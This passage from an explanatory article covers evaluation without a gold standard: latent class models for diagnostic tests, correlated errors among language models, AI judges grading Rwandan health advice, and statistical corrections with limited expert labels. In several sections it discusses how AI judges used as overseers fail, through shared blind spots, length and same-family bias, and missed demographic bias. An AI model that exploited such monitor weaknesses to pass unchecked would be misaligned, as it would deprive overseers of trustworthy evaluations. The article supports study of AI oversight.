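PCR therefore looks much better here than when culture is the reference standard. But with so few wounds, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from 68% to 100%. PCR and the Gram stain can also both detect dead bacteria, which do not grow in culture. If they raise the same false alarms, the model will count some of these as infections that culture missed. Dehghani and colleagues, some of whom work for the company behind the PCR panel, found high bacterial loads in seven of the nine wounds that only PCR had flagged, but they measured those loads by PCR too.

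### When two judges share errors

Return to the three judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Suppose judges 2 and 3 trained at the same hospital and learned the same bad habits. They are as accurate as before, but they are now both wrong on 12% of films instead of 6%, so they agree on 74% of films instead of 62%. Judge 1's errors are still unrelated to theirs. The same calculation now gives:

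| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| Judge 3 | 70% | 70% | 78% |

The method raises its estimates for judges 2 and 3 because they agree with each other, and lowers its estimate for judge 1 because judge 1 disagrees with them. A clinic that kept only the judge with the highest estimate would choose judge 2 and raise its error rate from 10% to 20%.

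The clinic could not detect the problem from the three agreement rates, because any agreement between judges 2 and 3 up to about 83% gives believable numbers. If they agreed on 90% of films, the formula would give judge 2 an impossible accuracy of about 105%. The full model for three tests has the same weakness, because it uses all seven frequencies to estimate its seven unknowns and has none left to test the fit.

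### Models that allow for dependence

Statisticians have built latent class models that drop the assumption of independence. In a latent trait model, each patient has a hidden characteristic, such as how heavy the infection is, that makes all the tests more or less likely to be positive, by an amount that differs from test to test. A multivariate probit model is more flexible because each pair of tests has its own correlation among the sick and another among the healthy.

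This flexibility adds many unknowns. Five tests have ten pairs, so the multivariate probit model needs 20 correlations, two for each pair, on top of the usual 11 unknowns. The total of 31 equals the number of independent frequencies from five tests. Four tests would give 21 unknowns but only 15 frequencies. In practice, evaluators add prior information, which is a range of plausible values for some of the unknowns.

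In *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) compared these models on simulated data, where the true accuracies are known. They simulated five tests on groups of 300 or 3,000 people, a fifth of whom had the disease. They gave all the models prior information about the first test, which represented an established but imperfect reference test.

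The model that assumes independence did well when the tests were independent but badly when they were not, particularly for tests that catch only 55% to 70% of sick people. With 3,000 people, its 95% intervals for sensitivity contained the true value only 15% of the time when the data followed the latent trait pattern, and 29% of the time when the correlations varied more from pair to pair.

The latent trait model could be even worse. With the more varied correlations, its typical errors in sensitivity and specificity added up to more than 13 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the independence model and 4 for the best version of the multivariate probit model. Its errors were also larger with 3,000 people than with 300, because more data only concentrated its estimates more tightly around the wrong values.

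Dependence between the tests did less damage when they caught 86% or more of sick people, because nearly every sick person tests positive on most of the tests at that level, however correlated the tests are.

Cerullo and colleagues recommend the multivariate probit model with constraints that suit the tests, such as allowing only positive correlations between certain pairs. This is good advice for someone who knows how the tests work, but it is harder to follow when the judges are AI models, because nobody can say in advance which pairs will share errors.

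### Three rapid tests for river blindness

River blindness is a parasitic disease spread by blackflies. Health programmes treat whole communities with preventive drugs and need to know when they can stop. The traditional test looks for parasites in a small piece of skin, but it is painful and misses light infections, so it is a poor reference standard.

*Assessing diagnostic accuracy of onchocerciasis rapid diagnostic tests* (Norman, Bassabi-Alladjie and colleagues, 2026) used latent class analysis to evaluate three rapid blood tests on 3,040 people in Mozambique, Ghana and Benin. SD BIOLINE is already on sale, and DDTD and GADx are new. The team ran the model both without prior information and with earlier field results for SD BIOLINE. Prior information on one test also helps keep the model from converging on the mirror solution.

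| Test | Sensitivity, no prior information | Sensitivity, with field results | Specificity, no prior information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD BIOLINE | 92.7% | 87.0% | 98.0% |
| DDTD | 88.4% | 86.6% | 98.7% |
| GADx | 92.8% | 92.0% | 98.6% |

The World Health Organization asks for a sensitivity of at least 89% and a specificity of at least 99.8% before a programme uses a test to decide whether to stop treatment. GADx met the sensitivity target in every version of the model, but no test met the specificity target. Missing the specificity target matters most where the disease has become rare. The model estimated prevalence in Benin at under 1%, and at that level GADx would give about 8 true positives and 13 false positives per 1,000 people.

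The sensitivity estimates are probably too high. Earlier studies estimated SD BIOLINE's sensitivity at about 81%, even on dried blood spots, as Norman and colleagues used it. Without prior information, their model estimates it at 93%. All three tests detect antibodies to the same parasite protein. Some infected people may not have these antibodies, so all three tests would be negative and the model would count them as three correct results.

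Denwood and colleagues illustrate this problem with intestinal roundworm. If a study uses two methods of counting worm eggs on the same stool sample, the hidden class is "has eggs in this sample" rather than "infected". Both methods will then look more sensitive to infection than they are, because neither is counted as wrong when it misses an infected child whose sample happens to contain no eggs. Denwood and colleagues suggest drawing a diagram of the biological steps from infection to each test result, which shows where two tests depend on the same step.

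Tests that work in different ways are less likely to share errors, but they may not measure the same thing. *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis* (Ngwewondo, Mbah and colleagues, 2026) combined a DNA test on genital swabs, a search for parasite eggs in urine and a visual examination in 143 women in Cameroon. A woman can have genital disease without passing eggs in her urine. Her urine test would then correctly find no eggs, but the model would treat that result as an error.

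### Do language models make the same mistakes?

When an evaluator asks ten language models to judge the same cases, the models' errors may not be independent, because many models learn from similar data.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the two models picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

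Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than by chance. The evaluator still cannot assume conditional independence, because a tempting wrong answer breaks it whatever the reason. Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

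Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure, CAPA, adjusts for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA is 0 when two models agree only as much as independent models with the same accuracies would be expected to, and it rises as they make more of the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

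Two papers from 2026 express shared errors as an effective number of judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is how many independent judges would give an equally precise average error rate. It does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The label for each question was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set, the average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6.

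All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of this quality would almost always have been right. Majority voting reached 72% accuracy, about the same as the best single model and far below the 94% expected from independent judges. Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy. Across all the datasets, these closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

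Kohli deliberately included many questions that people disagree on, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers. But question difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap on the main set.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well newer models pick the better of two replies. They made ten judges by giving five small, freely downloadable models two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56. These models were right on about 92% of 400 pairs, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

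The correlation of 0.56 is higher than the roughly 0.33 between judges 2 and 3 in the earlier example. For three models with 92% accuracy and this correlation, the three-judge formula would give an estimated accuracy of about 97% each. The estimated error rate would be less than half the measured 8%.

The 97% could also be right and some of the labels wrong. If 5% of the labels were wrong, three fully independent judges with a true accuracy of 97% would produce the same figures, because all three would seem to make an error wherever a label was wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed their estimate for the ten small judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels would matter much less for them. On a second dataset, the three leading models had a correlation of 0.60 and an accuracy of only 71%. Label errors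 could explain this only if about a quarter of the labels were wrong, which seems less likely, though human preferences can be noisy.

Errors were least correlated between leading and small models, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the combined group's majority vote was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three leading models from different companies (93.3%). Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of cases with trusted labels before relying on a group's agreement.

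## Can an AI judge replace the missing expert?

Agreement statistics need answers an evaluator can count, such as "sick" or "healthy". But a language model that advises a health worker writes several paragraphs, and somebody has to read them to check whether the advice is sound. When no clinician has time, evaluators increasingly use an AI judge, a language model that grades the output of another AI system or of a person.

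### How an AI judge works

The evaluator starts with a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each. One criterion might be whether the answer leaves out important information, scored from 1 to 5. The judge's prompt contains the rubric, the question and the answer, and often a few examples graded by people. It may also include an answer key or a clinical guideline. The judge returns its scores in a fixed format, usually with a short justification.

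In single grading, the judge scores one answer at a time. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found single grading in 42 of 49 studies. Ranking ten systems on one question takes 10 single grades but 45 pairwise comparisons. Pairwise comparison suits qualities that are hard to put on a scale, but the better of two answers may still be dangerous.

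A panel, or jury, combines several judgments by voting or averaging. The judgments can come from different models, different prompts or repeated runs of one model.

AI judges tend to favor longer answers, the first answer in a pair, and answers from related models. A typical prompt for comparing two answers, printed in *TrustJudge* (2025), includes instructions to ignore their order and length. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest stronger measures, such as randomizing the order and hiding which model wrote each answer. But only 13 of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed tested their judge for any bias.

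AI judges can also be too generous to work that looks plausible. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares the marks AI judges and experts gave to students' mathematics. In two of its worked examples, the judge named the student's key error and still gave too many marks. A judge's sensible justification is therefore weak evidence that its score is right.

### What agreement with experts establishes

Evaluators usually validate an AI judge by comparing its grades with those of experts, and AI judges can do well on this test. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, includes 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians each decided whether an answer met a criterion. According to *MeditronFO* (2026), the freely downloadable model Gemma-4-31B agreed with the physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another (0.698 against 0.672, where 1 is perfect agreement).

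On this task, the model's grades are about as close to a physician's as another physician's would be. The grades may still be wrong, because physicians can share a mistake. A judge with high agreement can also miss rare, serious errors, just as a program with high accuracy can miss an uncommon disease.

Agreement on one task also does not carry over to another. In the studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation but only from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning, where experts often disagree too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from the Thai bar exam. Three human examiners scored one answer 1, 7 and 8, while three AI judges scored it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The strictest examiner and all three AI judges noticed that the answer did not cite the decisive section of the law,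 but they differed on how much that mattered. The close agreement among the AI judges does not show which examiner was right.

### Questions from Rwandan health workers

Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, who provide basic care with limited training. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues asked 101 of these workers, in four districts, to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Nurses rejected the incomplete or inaudible recordings, which left 5,609 questions. Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses answered most of them, and so did five language models: Gemini-2, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and the medical model Meditron-70B.

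Six doctors from one district hospital then graded the answers to a random 524 questions, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria:

- agreement with medical consensus
- understanding of the question
- knowledge
- reasoning
- irrelevant content
- omission of important information
- severity of possible harm
- likelihood of harm
- clarity
- understanding of the local context
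- demographic bias, such as bias by age, gender or ethnicity

Two doctors graded each answer independently and then discussed any scores more than one point apart, with a third doctor supervising. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the doctors could not settle their differences.

In English, the average scores were 4.56 for Gemini-2, 4.53 for GPT-4o, 4.49 for o3-mini, 4.16 for DeepSeek R1 and 3.99 for Meditron. All five models scored significantly higher than the clinicians, and Gemini-2 scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron's output was unusable. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English, but still higher than the clinicians.

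The clinicians wrote much shorter answers, which probably lowered their scores. In one example, a health worker asked how to help a woman who had become distressed during a commemoration of the 1994 genocide. The clinician replied with one paragraph suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder and a referral to a psychiatrist. Gemini-2 wrote a long list that covered breathing exercises, food, sources of support and much else. The general practitioners averaged only 3.38 on omissions, compared with 4.02 on avoiding irrelevant content.

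The graders were general practitioners with three to five years' experience, about the same as the general practitioners who wrote answers. Their scores are peers' opinions of written advice, and nobody tested whether the advice worked in practice.

Rutunda and colleagues paid $9.17 for each graded answer. They calculate that if every community health worker in Rwanda asked one question per working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year even at a tenth of that price.

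### Five AI judges against the six doctors

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Claude-4.1-Opus, GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, MedGemma and GPT-OSS grade the same answers as the doctors, using the same rubric. The prompt included four examples of human scores and an instruction not to favor long answers. A judge counted as matching the doctors on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with 95% probability.

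Claude matched the doctors on four of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on three, and the others on two or fewer. GPT-5 was harsher than the doctors on eight criteria and Gemini was more lenient on eight, so the same system could look poor or excellent depending on the judge.

The best panel matched on five criteria, one more than Claude alone. It gave Claude a weight of 0.45, Gemini 0.38 and MedGemma 0.16. But the researchers chose these weights to fit the doctors' scores, which a clinic without doctors could not do. A plain average of the five judges needs no expert scores, but it matched on only one criterion.

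When the AI judges graded the same answers again, their scores were nearly the same (an average kappa of 0.90). Pairs of AI judges also agreed more than pairs of doctors did, with an average kappa of 0.53 against 0.32. But the average kappa between an AI judge and a doctor was only 0.22.

The judges did worst at detecting demographic bias. Virtually all of them gave perfect scores to all of the roughly 3,000 answers, although the doctors had found bias in some. Using a panel of judges could not fix this, because the average of several perfect scores is still perfect. A health ministry that relied on these judges would conclude that its system treated all groups of patients fairly, and the judges' agreement would seem to confirm it. The judges were better at grading whether an answer suited the local context, so general ignorance of Rwanda does not fully explain the failure.

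All the AI judges except GPT-5 were also too lenient on irrelevant content, which fits with their preference for longer answers. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.2 for the doctors and for GPT-5, but by 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. Because the models wrote longer answers than the clinicians, a judge that favors length would exaggerate the models' lead. The doctors were biased too, favoring answers written by people more strongly than any AI judge favored its own model family. This preference is presumably relative, since the same doctors gave the AI answers higher scores overall.

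In Kinyarwanda, four of the five judges moved further from the doctors' scores, MedGemma by the most (0.24 points), while GPT-OSS moved closer.

Williams and colleagues point out that a judge might disagree with the doctors because the judge is closer to the truth, and their data cannot settle whether it is. The five judges are 2025 models with a simple prompt, and newer models or a prompt with Rwandan guidelines might do better. As a judge on HealthBench, GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria tested. But HealthBench gives the judge yes-or-no criteria that physicians wrote for the particular case, so the physicians had already decided what a good answer must contain.

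### Putting expert reasoning into a judge

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a systematic way to do this. All of them work with Forum AI, which builds such judges. The method has four steps:

1. Senior experts evaluate examples of AI output and explain their reasoning in interviews.
2. A small team turns the recurring patterns into written standards with fixed categories.
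3. Other experts apply the standards to a set of examples, and a senior expert settles their disagreements.
4. Developers adjust the judge until it reproduces these labels about as well as the experts agree with one another, or until it stops improving.

The team tested the method on news rather than health. One judge sorts the sources that an AI answer cites into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets. For comparison, the researchers asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build their own judges of source quality from a short task description and some examples, without expert standards or labels. The expert-guided judge also used Claude Code.

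| Compared with the experts | Claude with expert standards | Claude alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole answers by their sources (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in an answer's score out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

Expert guidance clearly helped, most of all in spotting bad sources. Part of that advantage came from knowing the experts' definitions. For example, the experts counted all commercial content as bad, which the other judges had no way to know. Even the expert-guided judge only loosely matched the experts' ranking of whole answers.

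The method needs experts at the start to decide what counts as a good answer and to supply the labels used to test the judge. Goldfarb and colleagues spent several hundred hours on interviews across different fields, and they say that each new field needs its own experts and standards. They also do not know whether another equally qualified panel would have set different standards. The method could still save a great deal of expert time in health care, since one team could write standards for hundreds of clinics.

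### Cheap checks and shared gaps in knowledge

The best argument for AI judges is that most clinics have no panel of doctors to replace. In the Rwandan study, the most expensive judge, Claude, cost about 12 cents per answer. At that price, grading one answer per health worker per working day would cost less than $2 million a year. The judge could read every answer and apply the same rubric each time. Even if it missed half the dangerous answers, someone would have a chance to stop the other half, as long as staff did not treat a pass as proof of safety. Williams and colleagues think AI panels may already be good enough to screen out grossly unsuitable models.

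The main objection is that the judge and the model it grades may lack the same knowledge. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) gives the strongest version, arguing that using one model's judgment to justify another's is circular and that no improvement to the judge can fix this. Li, Akhtar and colleagues make the more practical point that agreement measures cannot distinguish accurate grading from "shared ignorance".

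Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

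However, more accurate models also got higher scores, and this effect was generally larger with more capable judges. This suggests the grading was not entirely circular. The grades reflect accuracy as well as a bias toward models that resemble the judge.

An AI judge needs less knowledge of its own when it is given the relevant facts. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports strong agreement between AI judges and clinicians on summaries of patient records, where the record supplies the facts. But judges do not always use such evidence well. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answer keys with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the key. GPT-4o often graded by what it had learned instead, and its accuracy fell by up to 49 points, while GPT-5's fell by less than 3. A judge like GPT-4o might mark down advice that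 correctly follows a local guideline if the guideline differs from what the judge has learned.

Other judges rely too heavily on a document they are given. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to spot answers that cited an outdated internet standard. With only the texts of the old and new standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24. When it was also given an official-looking record that omitted the fact that the new standards had replaced the old ones, it caught 1. GPT-5.5's catches fell from 23 to 9. When warned that the record was incomplete, three of the four judges tested recovered most of their lost catches, but the warning also brought back false alarms. Giving a judge an incomplete list of current guidelines could therefore be worse than giving it no list.

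Evaluators can find some faults in a judge before any expert sees its grades. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) checks for missing or constant scores, compares each judge with others, and tests whether it favors models from its own family. A check for constant scores would have flagged the demographic-bias grades in Rwanda, but it could not have shown that they were wrong, because unbiased answers would also deserve perfect scores. That required doctors who knew the patients' communities. A few expert grades can also help correct a judge's bias, although *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

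## How far does a small number of expert checks go?

An AI judge can grade every answer a system gives, but nobody knows how often the judge is wrong until someone qualified checks some of its grades. Each graded answer in the Rwandan study cost $9.17, so 200 checks at that rate would cost about $1,800. Statisticians have developed several ways to use a sample that small to correct thousands of cheap, unreliable grades.

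These methods treat the experts' grades as correct, so any mistakes in them carry over into the corrected figure. Tests of the methods rarely cover this problem. For example, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses known answer keys to simulate human audits of multiple-choice answers and does not fully model the auditors' mistakes.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of a system's answers. Experts have found that it accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (its specificity). The answers it passes are a mixture of correct answers and wrong ones that slipped through:

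pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for accuracy gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. If the judge rejected only 50% of wrong answers, the same pass rate would imply an accuracy of 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

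In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to AI judges. They show that a judge with the first pair of error rates overstates true accuracy below 75% and understates it above 75%, so systems look more alike than they are. If a system's accuracy improved from 60% to 90%, its pass rate would rise only from 66% to 84%.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the measured rates. In the example, J is 0.6. If the rates come from 200 randomly chosen answers graded by experts, the corrected accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 7.7 points, however many answers the judge grades. The experts' 200 grades alone would give a margin of about 5.2 points,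 so the evaluator would get a more precise estimate without the judge.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the experts alone. Their formula requires a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity to reach at least 85% on both, and more if the system's accuracy is far from 50%. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two replies, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, was good enough.

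### Measuring the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the two error rates. The evaluator measures how far the judge's grades are from the experts' on average and subtracts the difference:

estimated accuracy = judge's pass rate on all answers − (judge's pass rate on the expert sample − experts' pass rate on the same sample)

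Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On 200 other answers, drawn at random from the same source and graded by both the judge and experts, the judge's pass rate is 6 percentage points higher than the experts'. Subtracting 6 points from 80% gives an estimate that experts would pass 74% of the 10,000 answers.

The margin depends on how much the judge's error varies from answer to answer. The error is +1 when the judge passes a wrong answer, −1 when it rejects a right one, and 0 otherwise. If its standard deviation is 0.35, which means that the judge and the experts disagree on about 25 of the 200 answers, then:

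95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.35²/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/10,000) ≈ 4.9 points

The 200 expert grades alone would give a margin of about 6.1 points. The evaluator would need about 306 expert grades to reach 4.9 points without the judge. Having the judge grade a million answers would hardly help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 expert grades.

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided the expert sample is random. But a bad judge makes it less precise. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin would be 7.0 points, which is worse than using the experts alone. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by giving the judge a weight λ:

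estimated accuracy = experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7, which reduces the margin to 4.6 points.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models (414 to 494 votes per pair). They used 10% of the votes as the expert sample and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The average 90% interval was 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 for plain prediction-powered inference, and 27 to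 30 for PPI++.

However, the 40 to 50 human votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges, whose J was only 0.14 to 0.46, added nothing useful here. Using their verdicts uncorrected would have been worse, because for some combinations of judge and models the resulting interval almost never contained the true figure.

### Can old expert grades be reused?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that the Rogan-Gladen correction, unlike prediction-powered inference, still works when the system's accuracy changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

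Suppose experts checked the judge from the first example when the system was 50% accurate. The judge passed 60% of answers then, so its pass rate was 10 points too high. The system is now 83% accurate, and the judge passes 80% of answers. Subtracting the old 10 points gives 70%, which is 13 points too low, while the Rogan-Gladen formula still gives 83%. Prediction-powered inference needs new expert grades whenever the judge's average error may have changed.

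Using one set of judge error rates to correct the pass rates of several systems can make a comparison between them less accurate than no correction at all. Fiedler (2026) gives an example in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected pass rates put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

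The correction failed because the judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) than Gemma's (J = 0.09). PPI++ with separate expert grades for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points, and its interval did not include the true lead of 4.8 points.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before sharing error rates. This requires expert grades for each system, so sharing saves less labelling than intended. Passing this check also doesn't guarantee that the shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie.

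### A ceiling on the savings

How much expert labelling can a judge save at best? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt answer this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They consider yes-or-no grades, a random expert sample, and methods that are right on average and do not use the content of the questions. Under these conditions, they prove that no method is more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. The judge multiplies the value of each expert label by at most:

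1 / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true grades. If the judge agrees with the true grades at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right, r² cannot exceed 0.5. The multiplier is then at most 2, so 200 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts can give an estimate no more precise than 400 expert labels alone would, however many answers the judge grades.

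The reason is that a good system makes few errors, and a judge no better than the system makes at least as many errors of its own. Suppose a system gets 90 of every 100 answers right. The three judges below all agree with the experts on 90% of answers:

| Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Most that 100 expert labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 100 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 125 |
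| 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 180 |

The judge in the top row passes everything, much like the AI judges in Rwanda that gave nearly every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias. Using the top-row judge doesn't reduce the number of expert labels needed, even though its agreement rate is 90%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt also measured the multiplier on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two replies. With yes-or-no verdicts, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It was often well below 2, even when the judge was stronger than the model it graded.

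A more accurate judge raises the maximum multiplier. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the multiplier can reach 4. Such a judge could exist where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, but there may be none for a leading system on a task that is as hard to judge as to do.

Later work mostly tries to avoid the theorem's conditions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of answers. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses the text of the question and the replies to predict which verdicts from a judge, GPT-5.2, will match a person's. GPT-5.2 agreed with human voters on only 68% of comparisons, so there is much to gain from knowing which verdicts to trust. Both approaches use information the theorem leaves out, so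 they could in principle exceed the ceiling, but they depend on that information being reliable.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

All these methods need experts who can say whether an answer is right, but there may be no such expert for a case that involves several fields. A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) estimate accuracy from rejections like this, which machine learning researchers call complementary labels.

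In one method, each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The evaluator picks a specialist at random for each question and asks them whether the right answer is in their field. A yes gives the evaluator a full label, while a no only rules out one answer.

Let A be the system's accuracy, and let q be the share of rejections in which the system did not choose the answer that the specialist ruled out. A correct system answer always avoids the rejected one. If the system is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist is equally likely to have rejected any of them. The system therefore avoids the rejected answer with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), which gives:

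q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

Solving for A:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers and a true accuracy of 70%, q is 0.9, and the formula returns 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Rejections carry less information than full labels because any error in q is multiplied by K − 1. Yin and colleagues show that it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A rejections to match the information in one full label. In this example that is about 3.9, so 386 rejections provide as much information as 100 full labels.

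The evaluator would need about 515 questions to collect 386 rejections, because a quarter of the cases would be in the chosen specialist's field. The other 129 or so answers would be confirmations, which are full labels, and the evaluator would learn more from them than from all the rejections together. The method is therefore most useful for tasks where no single person can fully label the cases but somebody can recognise each right answer.

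Yin and colleagues tested it on Japanese financial reports, where the system had to identify a company's industry from 16 options, and on abstracts of medical papers sorted by disease. For every full label, they provided K − 1 rejections. The table shows the estimated accuracy with its average standard deviation:

| | Full labels only | Rejections only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 496 financial reports | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 18.0% ± 6.5 |
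| 3,269 financial reports | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 22.6% ± 2.6 |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% ± 1.0 | 68.8% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

Rejections helped on the medical abstracts but added little on the financial reports. With 16 options and an accuracy of about 20%, it takes roughly 71 rejections to match one full label.

The researchers generated the rejections in these tests from the answer keys instead of asking specialists, so the results confirm the mathematics but do not show how reliably specialists would rule cases out. If specialists in the four-answer example wrongly ruled out 5% of the cases in their own field and made no other mistakes, the estimate would fall from 70% to about 67%.

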